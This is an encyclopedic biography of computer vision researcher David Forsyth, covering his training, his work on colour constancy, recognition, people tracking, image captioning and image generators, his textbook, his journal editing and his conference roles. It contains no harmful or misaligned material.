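# David Forsyth: a career in computer vision and the path to AI safety research

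## Who is David Forsyth, and where has he studied and worked?

David A. Forsyth is a South African-born American computer scientist and a professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Since the 1980s he has worked on computer vision, the study of how to make computers extract information from images and video. Readers interested in AI safety are most likely to see his name on papers about adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model give the wrong answer), trojans (hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only in response to a particular trigger) and red-teaming (testing a model by trying to make it behave badly).

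### Computer vision, object recognition and classifiers

A computer receives a digital colour photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for the strength of the red, green and blue light at that point. A modest photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels is therefore three million numbers. None of them marks where a horse ends and the field behind it begins. If a cloud passes or the photographer steps to the left, almost every number changes, even though the horse has not. A vision program has to find something in the numbers that stays the same through such changes.

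Computer vision programs do different jobs. One might recover the three-dimensional shape of a room, while another might follow a walking person through a video. Object recognition is the job of identifying the objects in an image. In *Finding People and Animals in Large Collections of Images*, the abstract of a talk from his years at Berkeley, Forsyth said it would help someone with a huge, badly organised collection of pictures find the ones that contain a particular thing. He had built several programs of this sort, including one that reported whether an image contained a horse and another that reported whether it contained a naked or scantily clad person.

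Programs like these are classifiers, which take an input, such as an image, and return one label, here "horse" or "no horse". Older designs first compute measurements from the pixels, such as colour, texture or the arrangement of edges, and then apply a rule that turns the measurements into a label. A programmer can write the rule by hand, or a learning algorithm can fit it to examples that people have already labelled, adjusting the rule until its labels mostly match theirs. Neural networks, the usual choice today, learn both the measurements and the rule. Any of these classifiers can label a brown sofa as a horse or miss a real horse. They will also return a label for almost any image, however little it resembles the training examples, which is part of why adversarial examples are possible.

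The same abstract discusses a problem that arises throughout computer vision. An outline helps in recognising a horse, but finding the outline is easier once the horse has been recognised. Researchers tended to treat recognition and segmentation (dividing an image into the regions that belong together) as separate tasks. Forsyth argued that a program should use its internal description of an object to help pick that object out of the image, and that ideally it should learn the description from images.

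### Johannesburg and Oxford

Forsyth studied electrical engineering at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, where he took a BSc in 1984 and an MSc in 1986. He was introduced to computer vision there through a problem in gold mining. For his final undergraduate project, he worked on measuring the distribution of particle sizes from photographs, which mattered to local mining companies, as Moone reported in *Forsyth Named ACM Fellow* (2013), an article for the Illinois computer science department. The problem is a fair introduction to the field, since a program must decide where one particle ends and the next begins before it can measure either. "I got involved in that, and I found it interesting," Forsyth told Moone.

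He went on to a DPhil (Oxford's name for a PhD) at Balliol College, Oxford, supervised by J. Michael Brady, a researcher in robotics and machine vision. Vision, which had entered his work through a project in his engineering degree in Johannesburg, was now his main research subject. His thesis, *Colour constancy and its applications in machine vision*, deals with one of the unwanted changes described above. A white shirt reflects yellowish light under an old-fashioned bulb and bluish light under an open sky, yet people see it as white in both places. Colour constancy is this ability to judge the colour of a surface despite the colour of the light falling on it, and Forsyth wanted to give it to machines.

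Forsyth's doctorate is variously dated 1988 and 1989. His thesis is dated 1988, but when Illinois later hired him, the University of Illinois Board of Trustees' *Appointments to the Faculty, Administrative/Professional Staff, and Intercollegiate Athletic Staff* (2004) listed the degree as 1989, and the department gave the same year in the University of Illinois' *Alumni News* (2004). The dates can both be right, because an Oxford candidate takes the degree only after submitting the thesis, defending it before examiners and making any corrections, which can easily run into the next calendar year. The trustees' entry is an employer's record rather than Oxford's own register, but it is official and refers to the degree itself. It is therefore sensible to date the thesis to 1988 and the doctorate to 1989.

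After Balliol, Forsyth spent three years as a Prize Fellow at Magdalen, another Oxford college. The post, formally called a Fellowship by Examination, is a research position for people early in their careers, which the college awards by competition. He held it until 1991, so he probably started in 1988, about when he finished his thesis and before he formally had the degree. He continued to publish about colour, with support from Magdalen and from the Rhodes Trust, which funds overseas students at Oxford. The IEEE Computer Society's profile, *David A. Forsyth*, also lists an Oxford MA, which reflects standing in the university and requires no further study.

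### Iowa and Berkeley

In 1991, after a fixed-term research fellowship, Forsyth moved to the United States to become an assistant professor of computer science at the University of Iowa. Assistant professor is normally the first rank in an American academic career, below associate professor and full professor. In 1992 the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of university computer science, gave him two research awards, one of them for young investigators. He stayed at Iowa for three years.

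He joined the University of California, Berkeley, in 1994 and remained there for ten years. In the biography attached to his talk on finding people and animals, he described himself as an associate professor, and the University of Illinois Board of Trustees dated his full professorship at Berkeley from 2002. Several biographies, including one in the University of Illinois newsletter, call him a "professor" there for the whole decade. The IEEE Computer Society uses the same word for his three years at Iowa, when he was an assistant professor. Both the newsletter and the society use it loosely, for any member of the professorial faculty.

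By the end of this period, Forsyth had written more than eighty technical papers, according to InformIT's *David A. Forsyth*, an author biography on a bookseller's website that listed him in Berkeley's Computer Science Division. His biographies still mentioned his work on colour and shading, but he now called large-scale, general object recognition his primary interest, meaning programs that could handle large and highly varied collections of pictures. He had also written a textbook with Jean Ponce, a vision researcher then on the faculty at Illinois.

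### Illinois since 2004

Forsyth's appointment as professor of computer science at Illinois began on 16 August 2004, with indefinite tenure. The trustees didn't confirm it until November, which is why their document has a later date. He had already been a full professor at Berkeley, so the move brought no promotion, but it did change his colleagues. Ponce was now in the same department, with a grant from Toyota for modelling and recognising three-dimensional objects from photographs. Another colleague, Gerald DeJong, had federal money to build prior knowledge into a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin.

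The department was growing quickly. It had opened a new building, the Thomas M. Siebel Center, that April, and Forsyth was one of ten recruits, five of them assistant professors, who would bring the faculty to 57. Marc Snir, the head of department, wrote in the alumni newsletter that he was particularly happy with the two senior hires, Forsyth and the security researcher Carl Gunter from the University of Pennsylvania. The University of Illinois expected Forsyth to strengthen its existing vision group and complement its work in machine learning and graphics. It described his research on generic object recognition (recognising horses in general rather than one known horse) as drawing on physics, mathematics, probability and machine learning.

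Later collaborators at Illinois included Derek Hoiem, with whom Forsyth's group worked on describing unfamiliar objects by their attributes.

Since 2014 Forsyth has held the Fulton Watson Copp Chair in Computer Science. A named chair is a title funded by a donor's gift, which the university invests so that the holder can spend the income on research and teaching. The gift for this one came from the estate of Fulton Copp, who graduated from Illinois in electrical engineering in 1925. The University of Illinois' *Fulton Watson Copp Chair in Computer Science* lists one earlier holder, Michael Heath, from 2003 to 2012.

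Sources differ on when Forsyth was invested in the chair. Schmitt (2021) wrote in *Gifts in action*, an interview with Forsyth for the department, that the university invested him in 2014. But in November 2016, in *CS set to honor four distinguished faculty with named chairs and professorships*, Schmitt (2016) announced that the investiture would take place on the 29th of that month. The university's list of chair holders has Forsyth from 2014. Most likely he took the title and its funds that year, the ceremony followed two years later, and Schmitt conflated the two in the 2021 article.

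In that interview, Forsyth said that professors spend much of their careers getting noticed, which pushes them to follow research fashions. The chair gave him "some extra career wiggle room", which he used to write a textbook on probability and statistics for computer science students. His classes needed one, though he knew it would not make him famous. He spent the chair's money mostly on speculative projects that he could not yet fund through ordinary grants, to develop ideas until a government agency or a company might pay for them.

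### The start-up and other affiliations

One of those speculative projects led to a company. Forsyth became interested in generating pictures of people wearing particular clothes from photographs of the clothes alone, and he used chair funds to support a doctoral student, Kedan Li, who worked on the problem. Li built an app called Style Space, which let shoppers combine garments and see the result on a fashion model. According to the University of Illinois' *Visualizing a New Future for Fashion's Online Experience*, the two had worked together since Li entered the doctoral programme.

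In October 2020 Li and two fellow doctoral students, Jeffrey Zhang and Min Jin Chong, founded Revery AI to sell virtual dressing rooms to online retailers. The University of Illinois Research Park, which housed the firm in its incubator, reported an early investment of $125,000 from the Californian start-up investor Y Combinator and a later undisclosed sum from the investment firm TSVC. The founders told the news site TechCrunch that their software could process more than a million garments a week from pictures already in retailers' catalogues.

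Forsyth was involved in Revery AI as a doctoral adviser, according to the University of Illinois' *Virtual Dressing Room Startup Revery.ai Applying Computer Vision to the Fashion Industry* (2021). Neither the Research Park nor Y Combinator names him among the company's founders, though money from his chair helped pay for the research behind it.

He has also been an adjoint professor at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC), a small graduate institute for computer science, while a professor at Illinois. The source is TTIC's profile *Dr. David Forsyth*, which doesn't include a starting date. TTIC wrote it during his second term as editor-in-chief of a leading vision journal, a term that had begun by November 2016, so the profile is probably some years old and he may no longer hold the position.

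At Illinois, he is also connected to the Information Trust Institute, which works on the security and reliability of computer systems. Schmitt called him one of its researchers in 2021, and the institute's page on him, the University of Illinois' *David Forsyth*, includes his chair title. It is unclear how much of his research he does through the institute. The page lists his interests as computer vision, computer graphics and machine learning, as do his other university listings.

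His main post has not changed. In an October profile, *For David Forsyth, "Vision is more interesting than anything else"*, Wranovics (2025) still described him as holder of the Copp Chair in what is now the Siebel School of Computing and Data Science. "I don't really specialize, I kind of roam around and do things," Forsyth told Wranovics. The university's electrical and computer engineering directory (the University of Illinois' *David Forsyth*) still lists him as a professor of computer science with an office in the Siebel Center. His recent courses include computer vision, optimisation for vision and the engineering of autonomous vehicles.

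## What did he contribute to computer vision?

Forsyth told Wranovics that he roams around, and his papers show it. ML Anthology's catalogue of his conference papers, *Forsyth, David A*, includes work on finding glass in photographs, searching Latin manuscripts and interpreting sign language. Much of the rest belongs to five lines of research, described below in roughly the order he took them up.

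### Colour under changing light

His first contribution grew out of his doctorate on colour constancy. A camera's reading depends on both the surface and the light, so a reddish patch in a photograph may be due to either. Forsyth presented his method in a conference paper, *A Novel Approach to Colour Constancy* (1988), and expanded it in a journal article, *A Novel Algorithm for Color Constancy* (1990). He defined a surface's colour as the reading it would give under one fixed reference light, without trying to recover everything about how the surface reflects light. He wrote a program to predict that reading from a photograph taken under a different, unknown light.

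The program relies on the fact that a surface cannot reflect more light than falls on it. A given light can therefore produce only a limited set of camera readings, called its gamut. If a photograph contains a strong red reading, the light cannot have been deep blue.

An example with only the red channel shows how this works. Suppose that under the reference light, red readings run from 0 for a black surface to 200 for the most reflective one. In a photograph taken under an unknown light, the highest red reading is 100. To convert the photograph to the reference light, the program multiplies all its red readings by the same number, *m*. This number cannot be more than 2, because a larger *m* would raise the highest reading above 200, which no surface could produce under the reference light. The unknown light must therefore be at least half as strong in red as the reference light. A photograph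 of surfaces that reflect little red light limits *m* less. If its highest reading is 50, *m* could be anything up to 4, even if the photograph was taken under the reference light and the correct *m* is 1.

Forsyth's main program, Crule, uses three multipliers, for red, green and blue. The readings possible under the reference light form a solid in three dimensions, and Crule finds every set of multipliers that would bring all the colours in the photograph inside it. Usually many sets qualify. Crule picks the one that spreads the colours out most, on the assumption that the scene contains a good variety of surfaces. (Forsyth measured the spread by the sum of the three multipliers, although the volume of the solid actually grows with their product.)

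He tested Crule on three collages, each made from 60 pieces of coloured paper, under six different lights. To find the reference gamut, he had photographed 180 papers under white light. Crule made each paper's colour much more consistent from light to light, except under red light. It failed badly there because so little green and blue light reached the camera that the readings in those channels were too coarse to scale up. Crule also did worse on the collage with the narrowest range of colours, as the one-channel example would suggest.

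Forsyth compared Crule with Edwin Land's Retinex algorithm, which assumes that the average surface colour is the same in every scene. This holds for a single collage under several lights, and in that test Retinex did slightly better than Crule. But when Forsyth put red borders on the collage, Retinex gave the picture a green cast, while Crule's output hardly changed. He pointed out that real scenes often differ in average colour, as a forest does between spring and autumn.

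The collages were flat, faced the camera and were lit by a single even light with no shadows. Forsyth admitted that the problem in this form was "only marginally relevant to building machines that can see", though he thought researchers had to solve it before they could attempt harder versions.

Other researchers developed the method under the name gamut mapping, which Finlayson and Xu credit to Forsyth in *Convex Programming Color Constancy*. It was among the most successful approaches a decade later. In *A Comparison of Computational Color Constancy Algorithms*, Barnard, Martin and colleagues (2002) tested several variants alongside other leading methods on 33 scenes under 11 lights. The IEEE Computer Society calls the method "still widely used", but its profile of Forsyth seems to date from about 2005, before neural networks took over much of the field.

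Forsyth also worked with Andrew Zisserman, a vision researcher at Oxford, on the light that surfaces cast on one another. A white wall beside a red carpet turns slightly pink, and the inside of a corner is brighter than the lamp alone would make it. This is a problem for shape from shading, a technique for working out the slope of a surface from its brightness, when the method assumes that only the lamp lights each point. The IEEE Computer Society says the work showed that shape from shading "could not work", but this is too strong, since Forsyth published papers on recovering shape from shading in 1998 and 2006.

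### Measurements that survive a change of viewpoint

Zisserman also worked on Forsyth's next project, with Joseph Mundy of General Electric and Charlie Rothwell, a doctoral student at Oxford. They wanted to recognise objects using projective invariants, quantities that depend on an object's shape but stay the same wherever the camera is. Lengths in an image shrink with distance, and ratios of lengths change when the camera views an object at a slant, so neither is a projective invariant.

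The simplest quantity that stays the same under perspective projection is the cross-ratio of four points on a straight line. If the points are A, B, C and D, in that order, it is (AC × BD) / (BC × AD), where AC is the distance from A to C. For points at 0, 1, 2 and 3, this gives (2 × 2) / (1 × 3) = 4/3.

Suppose a slanted view sends each point *x* to *x*/(*x* + 1). The four points move to 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, and the equal gaps between them become 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12. The new cross-ratio is (2/3 × 1/4) / (1/6 × 3/4), or 1/6 divided by 1/8, which is again 4/3.

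Flat shapes, such as a set of five lines or a pair of ellipses, have similar invariants. A recognition program can calculate these from the lines and curves in a photograph and use them to look up an object in a library, so it doesn't have to try every object in turn or work out the camera's position first. It then lays the stored outline over the photograph to check the match. Forsyth and his colleagues later extended the approach to some solid objects, including vases and other shapes with rotational symmetry.

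This approach didn't solve recognition in general, partly because a single photograph of an arbitrary set of points in three dimensions has no such invariants. The object needs some special structure, such as symmetry. Small measurement errors can also lead to the wrong match. If a program places the third point at 2.1 instead of 2, the cross-ratio drops from 1.33 to 1.27, which could easily belong to another object in a large library. The program must also work out which lines belong to the same object before it can calculate anything, which is much of the difficulty in a cluttered room.

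Even with perfect measurements, an invariant identifies only a particular rigid shape. Horses differ in their proportions, and each horse changes shape when it bends a leg.

### Finding and tracking people

People bend too, and their clothes vary. In *Finding Naked People* (1996), Margaret Fleck, Forsyth and Christoph Bregler avoided the problem of clothes and used a looser description of the body. Their program first marked areas that could be skin, which has a limited range of colours and little texture. It then searched these areas for long shapes with roughly parallel sides, which might be limbs, and tried to join them in ways a human skeleton allows. If it could assemble enough of a body, it reported a naked person.

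They tested the program on 138 pictures of naked people, mostly from the internet, and 1,401 other pictures. It flagged about 72 of the first group (52%) and about 48 of the others (3%), so 60% of the pictures it flagged contained a naked person. In the abstract of his talk on finding people and animals, Forsyth said that a program of this kind could do the job "quite accurately", which overstates how well the 1996 version worked. The more lasting idea was to describe an object as a set of parts, with rules for how they fit together. In 1997 he and Fleck published *Body Plans*, which applied this idea to horses as well as people.

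These programs found limbs entirely from the bottom up, from pixels to parts to bodies. Forsyth wanted knowledge of the whole body to guide the search for its parts, and he pursued this first with Sergey Ioffe and then with Deva Ramanan, both doctoral students at Berkeley. Ramanan worked on video, where most programs for tracking a person's limbs needed someone to mark the limbs in the first frame and seldom recovered once they lost the person.

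Ramanan and Forsyth's 2003 tracker started automatically. It collected everything in the video that might be a limb and looked for candidates that kept the same appearance from frame to frame, since the clothing on a real arm stays the same while a chance alignment of edges soon disappears. In 2005, with Zisserman, they found a simpler way to start tracking. Their program looked for a frame in which the person was in an easily recognised pose, such as a stride seen from the side, learned the colours of each limb from that frame, and used them to find the limbs in the others. If it lost the person, it could use the same colours to find them again.

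In its profile of Forsyth, the IEEE Computer Society calls this the first robust and accurate tracker of arms and legs that didn't need to be started by hand. The profile is partly in the first person, so the judgement may be Forsyth's own. His group also used the tracker on animals, and linked it to a library of recorded human movements to label what people in a video were doing.

### Words and pictures

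During the tracking work, Forsyth was also trying to get computers to learn the names of objects from captioned photographs. Picture libraries already had keywords for thousands of images, but a caption such as "tiger, grass" doesn't show which part of the picture is the tiger. In *Object Recognition as Machine Translation* (2002), Pinar Duygulu, Kobus Barnard, Nando de Freitas and Forsyth treated this like the problem of learning a dictionary from a text and its translation, when nobody has marked which word corresponds to which. Barnard had previously researched colour constancy and was the lead author of the 2002 comparison that included Forsyth's gamut mapping.

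Their program divided each picture into regions and sorted the regions into 500 types by colour, texture, shape and position. It then estimated how likely each type was to go with each word, using expectation-maximisation, a method that alternates between guessing the matches and updating the probabilities.

Suppose one picture has the keywords "tiger" and "grass", with a striped region and a green one, and another has "grass" and "sky", with a green region and a blue one. At the start, the program gives the green region a 1/3 chance of meaning each word. It splits each word evenly between the regions in its picture and adds up the results. Green gets half of "grass" from each picture, but half of "tiger" and half of "sky" from only one each, so its chance of meaning "grass" rises to 1/2. The striped region is now more likely than the green one to mean "tiger". When the program divides the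 words again using these new probabilities, green's chance of meaning "grass" rises to 3/5. Repeating the process separates the words further.

The team trained the program on 4,500 pictures from the Corel photograph collection, with a vocabulary of 371 words, and tested it on 500 more. It predicted some words well, but it couldn't tell a "train" from a "locomotive", so the team grouped such words together. Feng, Manmatha and Lavrenko (2004) later compared it with their own method on the same pictures, in *Multiple Bernoulli Relevance Models for Image and Video Annotation*. They found that it gave a correct picture at least once for only 49 of the 260 words in the test set, while their method did so for 122.

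By 2009, Forsyth was working on objects that a program couldn't name. In *Describing Objects by Their Attributes*, Ali Farhadi, Ian Endres, Derek Hoiem and Forsyth trained classifiers for properties such as "furry" and "has a wheel". A program trained without any pictures of goats could still describe a goat as furry and four-legged. It could also identify what was unusual about a familiar object, such as a missing wheel.

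Properties were difficult to learn because they tend to occur together. A classifier trained on photographs of cars may learn to detect shiny metal instead of wheels, and then fail on a wooden cart. To prevent this, the team chose the measurements for "wheel" by comparing cars whose wheels were visible with cars whose wheels were not, since both are shiny. They trained on 20 kinds of object and tested on 12 others. Christoph Lampert and colleagues presented a similar idea at the same conference, so the two groups share credit for it.

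*Every Picture Tells a Story* (2010), led by Farhadi, moved on to describing pictures in whole sentences. The program estimated an object, an action and a scene from the picture, for example "horse, ride, field", and did the same for each sentence in a collection. It then chose the sentence whose three elements best matched the picture's, so it did not write new sentences, despite the subtitle *Generating Sentences from Images*. Cyrus Rashtchian, Peter Young and Julia Hockenmaier, who worked on language at Illinois, gathered the data by paying people online to write five sentences for each of 1,000 photographs.

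Forsyth's group has a good claim to have made learning from captioned pictures a serious research programme, but it was not the first to have the idea. Forsyth told Wranovics in 2025 that he was "the guy who started the whole thing about describing images with words", though in a much cruder form than today's. That isn't literally true, because in 1988 Elisabeth André, Gerd Herzog and Thomas Rist described SOCCER, a system that produced a running commentary on film of football matches. In 1999, Yasuhide Mori, Hironobu Takahashi and Ryuichi Oka published a method for learning to attach keywords to parts of pictures, two years before Barnard and Forsyth's first paper on the subject. In the 2004 comparison, though, the 1999 method succeeded with only 19 words, against 49 for the translation model.

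### What image generators get right and wrong

Since 2023, much of Forsyth's work has been about programs that make pictures, including how much they represent about the scenes they depict. *StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More* (Bhattad, McKee, Hoiem and Forsyth, 2023) studied StyleGAN, which turns a list of numbers into a picture. It found that adding the same set of offsets to the numbers for any picture made StyleGAN produce a depth map of that scene, in which brightness stands for distance. Other sets of offsets produced maps of the direction each surface faced (its "normal"), its underlying colour ("albedo") or the shading on it.

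Nobody had trained StyleGAN to make such maps, and the researchers did not alter it. They found the offsets by searching over about 2,000 generated scenes, which took less than two minutes for each kind of map. As a check, they searched for offsets that would swap the left and right halves of a picture and found none, so the search could not make StyleGAN produce just any change to a picture.

StyleGAN's average depth error was 0.1019, compared with 0.1237 to 0.1390 for four networks built to estimate depth. Its error for surface direction was worse, at 0.0834 compared with about 0.05. Generated scenes have no true depths, so the team measured depth error against the output of another network, ZoeDepth. They had also used ZoeDepth to find the offsets. This gave StyleGAN an advantage over the other networks, so its depth result is weaker than it looks. The method works only on pictures StyleGAN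 generates, not on photographs.

Bhattad and Forsyth had also found offsets that changed the lighting in a generated room. Lighting doesn't affect a room's shape, so maps of depth and surface direction should stay the same when it changes. When they applied these offsets, StyleGAN's maps changed less than those from the specialised networks.

But image generators also make basic geometric mistakes. In a correct picture, parallel lines in the scene, such as the edges of a straight road, meet at a single vanishing point, and shadows cast by one lamp match its position. *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!* (Sarkar, Mai and colleagues, including Forsyth, 2023) tested whether generated pictures follow these rules.

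They first trained an ordinary classifier to tell real pictures from generated ones by their pixels, and kept the pictures on which it did no better than chance. Then they trained three more classifiers without the pixels. One used the outlines of objects and their shadows, another the straight lines in the picture, and the third a map of its perspective. If these classifiers could still identify generated pictures, they could not be relying on fine texture.

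The team scored each classifier by how often it would rank a random generated picture as more suspicious than a random real one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On indoor pictures where the pixel classifier scored 0.51, the line classifier scored 0.82. The perspective classifier scored 0.84 on outdoor pictures, and the perspective and shadow classifiers each scored 0.80 on a mixture of indoor and outdoor pictures. The classifiers were trained on pictures from one generator, Kandinsky, but also worked on pictures from DALL-E 3, Adobe Firefly, PixArt-α and Stable Diffusion XL. They did not work on pictures from DeepFloyd until the team trained on those too.

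These results are strong, but weaker than the "near perfect classification" that Forsyth, Vavilala and Bhattad reported in *Using primitives (at last!)*, their slides for a 2025 workshop. A high score also doesn't prove that every difference between real and generated pictures is a mistake, since the generated rooms might just contain different furniture. The team reduced this risk by generating pictures from captions of the real ones, and in many examples the classifiers responded to visible errors, such as two chairs with shadows from different lights.

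Forsyth told Wranovics that generators can be "fantastically stupid" about simple geometry, and that more recent work suggests the fault is built deep into them, though nobody knows how. In his slides, he guesses that the cause is the design of the denoiser, the network that most current generators use to turn random noise into a picture step by step. Sarkar and colleagues had already suspected that more training data wouldn't be enough to fix the problem, because correct shadows and perspective require distant parts of a picture to be precisely consistent. In an undated talk abstract, *What diffusion models do*, Forsyth argued that such faults don't matter if people only want the models "to make commercial art cheaper or public discourse nastier". But they matter a great deal when someone uses a generator to work out facts about a real scene.

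Newer generators' images look much better. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional annotators scored OpenAI's GPT Image 2 at 8.80 out of 10 for real-world fidelity, up from 4.98 for GPT Image 1. But people are poor judges of lighting. In *Shedding Light* (2026), Giroux, Hilliard and colleagues asked 16 generators to add a grey ball to real indoor photographs, then measured where the light on it seemed to come from. The best, FLUX.1 Fill, was typically off by 11 degrees, and the worst, Stable Diffusion 3.5, by 35. FLUX.1 Fill dates from November 2024, and later models were no more accurate. Most of the errors were too small for people to notice.

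There has been some progress on perspective. *Enhancing Diffusion Models with 3D Perspective Geometry Constraints* describes a way to add the rules of perspective to a generator's training. People preferred the results to those of Stable Diffusion 2 in 70% of comparisons, but this was again a judgement by eye. None of these tests repeats the 2023 measurements of shadows and vanishing points on the newest models, so it is uncertain whether any of those models has overcome the fault.

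Forsyth has responded by giving users more control over geometry. *Generative Blocks World* (2026), by Vaibhav Vavilala, Forsyth, Bhattad and two others, returns to an idea from the 1970s, that a program can describe a scene as a collection of simple solid shapes. In the version Forsyth described in his slides, a program fits these shapes to a picture, and the user moves them or the camera. The program then carries the original surface textures over to the new arrangement, and an ordinary generator fills the gaps. He called the return of such shapes an "unfashionable hypothesis".

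## What has he done as author, editor and conference organiser, and which prizes has he won?

Forsyth has co-written a widely used textbook, edited computer vision's leading journal for four years and helped run eight of the field's main conferences. His two most recent prizes were for service to the field and for research.

### The computer vision textbook

Forsyth and Jean Ponce put draft chapters of *Computer Vision: A Modern Approach* online before they published it. Forsyth took some trouble over the fonts and asked readers to email him if they couldn't read or print the files. The University of Surrey kept a copy of the third draft, and a Temple University course file reproduces the same contents page, so some lecturers were probably using the book before it was published.

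The first edition came out in late 2002. A French bookseller dates *Computer Vision* (2002) to 26 November, but the copyright date is 2003, so references to the book use both years. The edition had 26 chapters and 150 exercises, according to the publisher's page, InformIT's *Computer Vision* (2003).

The book begins with how a camera forms an image, including the geometry of lenses and the physics of shading and colour. It then covers "early vision", the measurements a program can make without identifying what is in the picture, such as edges and texture in one image or depth from several. "Mid-level vision" groups those measurements into regions (segmentation) and follows them as they move. "High-level vision" is mainly about recognising objects. The book therefore covers segmentation before recognition, although Forsyth had argued at Berkeley that each depends on the other.

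Forsyth and Ponce kept this order in the second edition (copyright 2012) but cut the book to 22 chapters. They merged three chapters on cameras into one and reduced a chapter on aspect graphs (catalogues of the distinct views an object can present) to part of another. They gave recognition much more space. The first edition had one chapter on classifiers, while InformIT's *Computer Vision* (2012) lists separate chapters on learning to classify, classifying whole images, detecting objects within them and open questions in recognition. They also added a chapter on looking at people and a section on Kinect, Microsoft's depth-sensing camera for video games. The blurb for a Chinese reprint of Forsyth and Ponce's *Computer Vision* (2012) advertised simpler treatment of some topics, more applications and fuller coverage of recognition.

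Several sections deal with problems from Forsyth's own papers, including colour constancy, identifying explicit images, tracking people by their appearance and describing unfamiliar objects by their attributes.

There is good evidence that universities used the book, but not of how it compared with its rivals. TTIC lists MIT, Wisconsin–Madison, Georgia Tech, Illinois and Berkeley among those that adopted it, and Forsyth has taught at the last two. Zabih (2013), in *Farewell state of the journal*, called it "widely used", but he was introducing Forsyth as his successor. According to a biography on the website of Abbey's, an Australian bookseller, the book has appeared in two editions and four languages. None of these sources gives sales figures or says how many courses used it.

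The second edition appeared just before autumn 2012, when a neural network won a major image recognition contest by a wide margin. Within a few years, most vision researchers were using deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. The book's chapter on learning to classify covers older methods, such as support vector machines. Its detailed table of contents has no section on neural networks, so a student could not learn from the book how a current recognition system works.

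The chapters on cameras, light and geometry have aged much better. *Foundations of Computer Vision*, a later textbook from MIT, similarly says of the field as a whole that researchers neglected some older ideas in the first years after 2012, but that many have since returned.

Forsyth and Ponce have not published a third edition. When Pearson listed their *Computer Vision* (2026) as an electronic textbook in March 2026, it was still the second edition, advertised as "the most complete treatment of modern computer vision methods", which it has not been for years. Richard Szeliski updated his rival textbook, *Computer Vision: Algorithms and Applications*, in 2022 with new material on deep learning.

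Forsyth has since written two textbooks on his own. His chair at Illinois gave him the freedom to write *Probability and Statistics for Computer Science* (2018). *Applied Machine Learning* (2019) builds on that book and covers neural networks.

### Editing TPAMI

Forsyth was an associate editor of *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* (TPAMI), a leading journal for computer vision and machine learning, before he became its editor-in-chief.

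According to an IEEE Computer Society (2018) call for applicants for similar posts, an editor-in-chief's main duties are to seek out good papers, appoint the editorial board with the approval of the society's publications board, make sure that reviewers are competent and prompt, and settle disputes. One of Forsyth's first acts was to appoint eight board members, including his former student Deva Ramanan. He introduced them in *Editor's note* in the February issue (Forsyth, 2013).

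He served from January 2013 to December 2016. The starting date is in TCPAMI's *Past Officers* (2022), a list kept by the IEEE Computer Society's technical committee for the field. The list has no end date for Forsyth and no successor, but Sven Dickinson's *Incoming EIC Editorial* (2017) opened the January 2017 issue. The Abbey's biography wrongly gives the dates as 2014 to 2017. Forsyth probably served two two-year terms, since the society was advertising terms of that length in *Seeking Editor in Chief* (2014) and his three predecessors at TPAMI each served four years.

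After his first year as editor, Forsyth (2014) reported in *State of the Journal* that the journal received 944 papers in 2011 and accepted 171 of them. In 2012 it received 1,033, and the average wait fell from 4.8 months to 3.6 for a first decision and from 10 months to 7.8 for acceptance. Both years came before his editorship, and Forsyth credited the associate editors-in-chief and extra pages that Zabih had arranged. The acceptance figures may overstate the improvement, because the journal was still considering papers from 2012 and the average did not yet include the slowest acceptances.

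### Running conferences

Computer vision researchers publish much of their best work at three conferences. The Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR) is held every year, the International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV) in odd years and the European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV) in even years. Each has program chairs, who oversee paper selection, and general chairs, who are responsible for the whole event, including its venue and budget.

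The program chairs of ECCV 2018 (2018) reported that four of them designed and ran a review by 1,199 reviewers and 126 area chairs (senior researchers who each oversee a batch of papers). The conference accepted 776 papers, or 31.8% of those submitted. The program chairs took part in decisions only when area chairs could not agree. By custom they could not submit their own papers, but general chairs with no part in the review could.

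Forsyth has been a program chair five times and a general chair three times, always jointly with others.

| Year | Conference | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | CVPR | Program co-chair |
| 2006 | CVPR | General co-chair |
| 2008 | ECCV | Program co-chair |
| 2011 | CVPR | Program co-chair |
| 2015 | CVPR | General co-chair |
| 2018 | CVPR | Program co-chair |
| 2019 | ICCV | General co-chair |
| 2021 | CVPR | Program co-chair |

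Each of his biographies omits some of these roles. The Abbey's biography leaves out CVPR 2015, which TTIC's includes, but TTIC's list stops at 2018. Adams's article for the Illinois computer science department, *CS professor David Forsyth wins Mark Everingham Prize* (2024), leaves out the last three roles in the table and appears to assign the 2008 one to CVPR instead of ECCV.

The conferences' own publications confirm some of his later roles. The printed guide to CVPR 2018 (2018) lists Forsyth as a program chair, alongside Ivan Laptev, Aude Oliva and Ramanan. For 2021, he signed the joint *Message from the general and program chairs* (2021), and his biography specifies whether he was a general or program chair. Of the three biographies, only the Abbey's mentions his ICCV 2019 role.

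The job grew much larger over those two decades. Forsyth's fellow program chair Georgia Gkioxari wrote in RSIP Vision's *CVPR Daily* (2021) that 240 area chairs handled about 30 papers each at CVPR 2021. That is roughly 7,200 papers, about three times as many as ECCV received in 2018.

Forsyth also advised the program committee of CVPR 2024. According to his biography, he served six terms on the program committee of SIGGRAPH, the main computer graphics conference. SIGGRAPH's history archive lists him only on the 2003 papers jury and the 2007 courses committee, but it may be incomplete.

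### Protecting children from online pornography

While at Berkeley, Forsyth sat on a National Research Council committee that studied how to protect children from pornography on the internet. The council advised the US government on science and technology, and Congress had asked for the study. Dick Thornburgh, a former US attorney general, chaired the committee. Forsyth had helped write the program that searched for naked people in photographs.

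In its 2002 report, *Youth, Pornography, and the Internet*, the committee concluded that filters could block most sexually explicit material, but only if users accepted that they would also block a lot of harmless material. Filters might suit a parent or school whose priority was preventing exposure, but would be a poor choice for someone who needed wide access to information.

Forsyth's own program shows why this trade-off is hard to avoid. In its 1996 test, it flagged 52% of pictures showing naked people and about 3.4% of others. At those rates, if 100 out of 10,000 pictures showed naked people, it would correctly flag 52 and wrongly flag about 340, so roughly seven in every eight flagged pictures would be harmless. A stricter setting would reduce the false alarms but miss more pictures of naked people.

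The committee didn't think any single technical or legal measure would be enough. It compared the internet to a swimming pool, where fences and alarms help but teaching children to swim matters most. It wanted adults to teach children how to use the internet safely and how to deal with what they found there.

### Doctoral students
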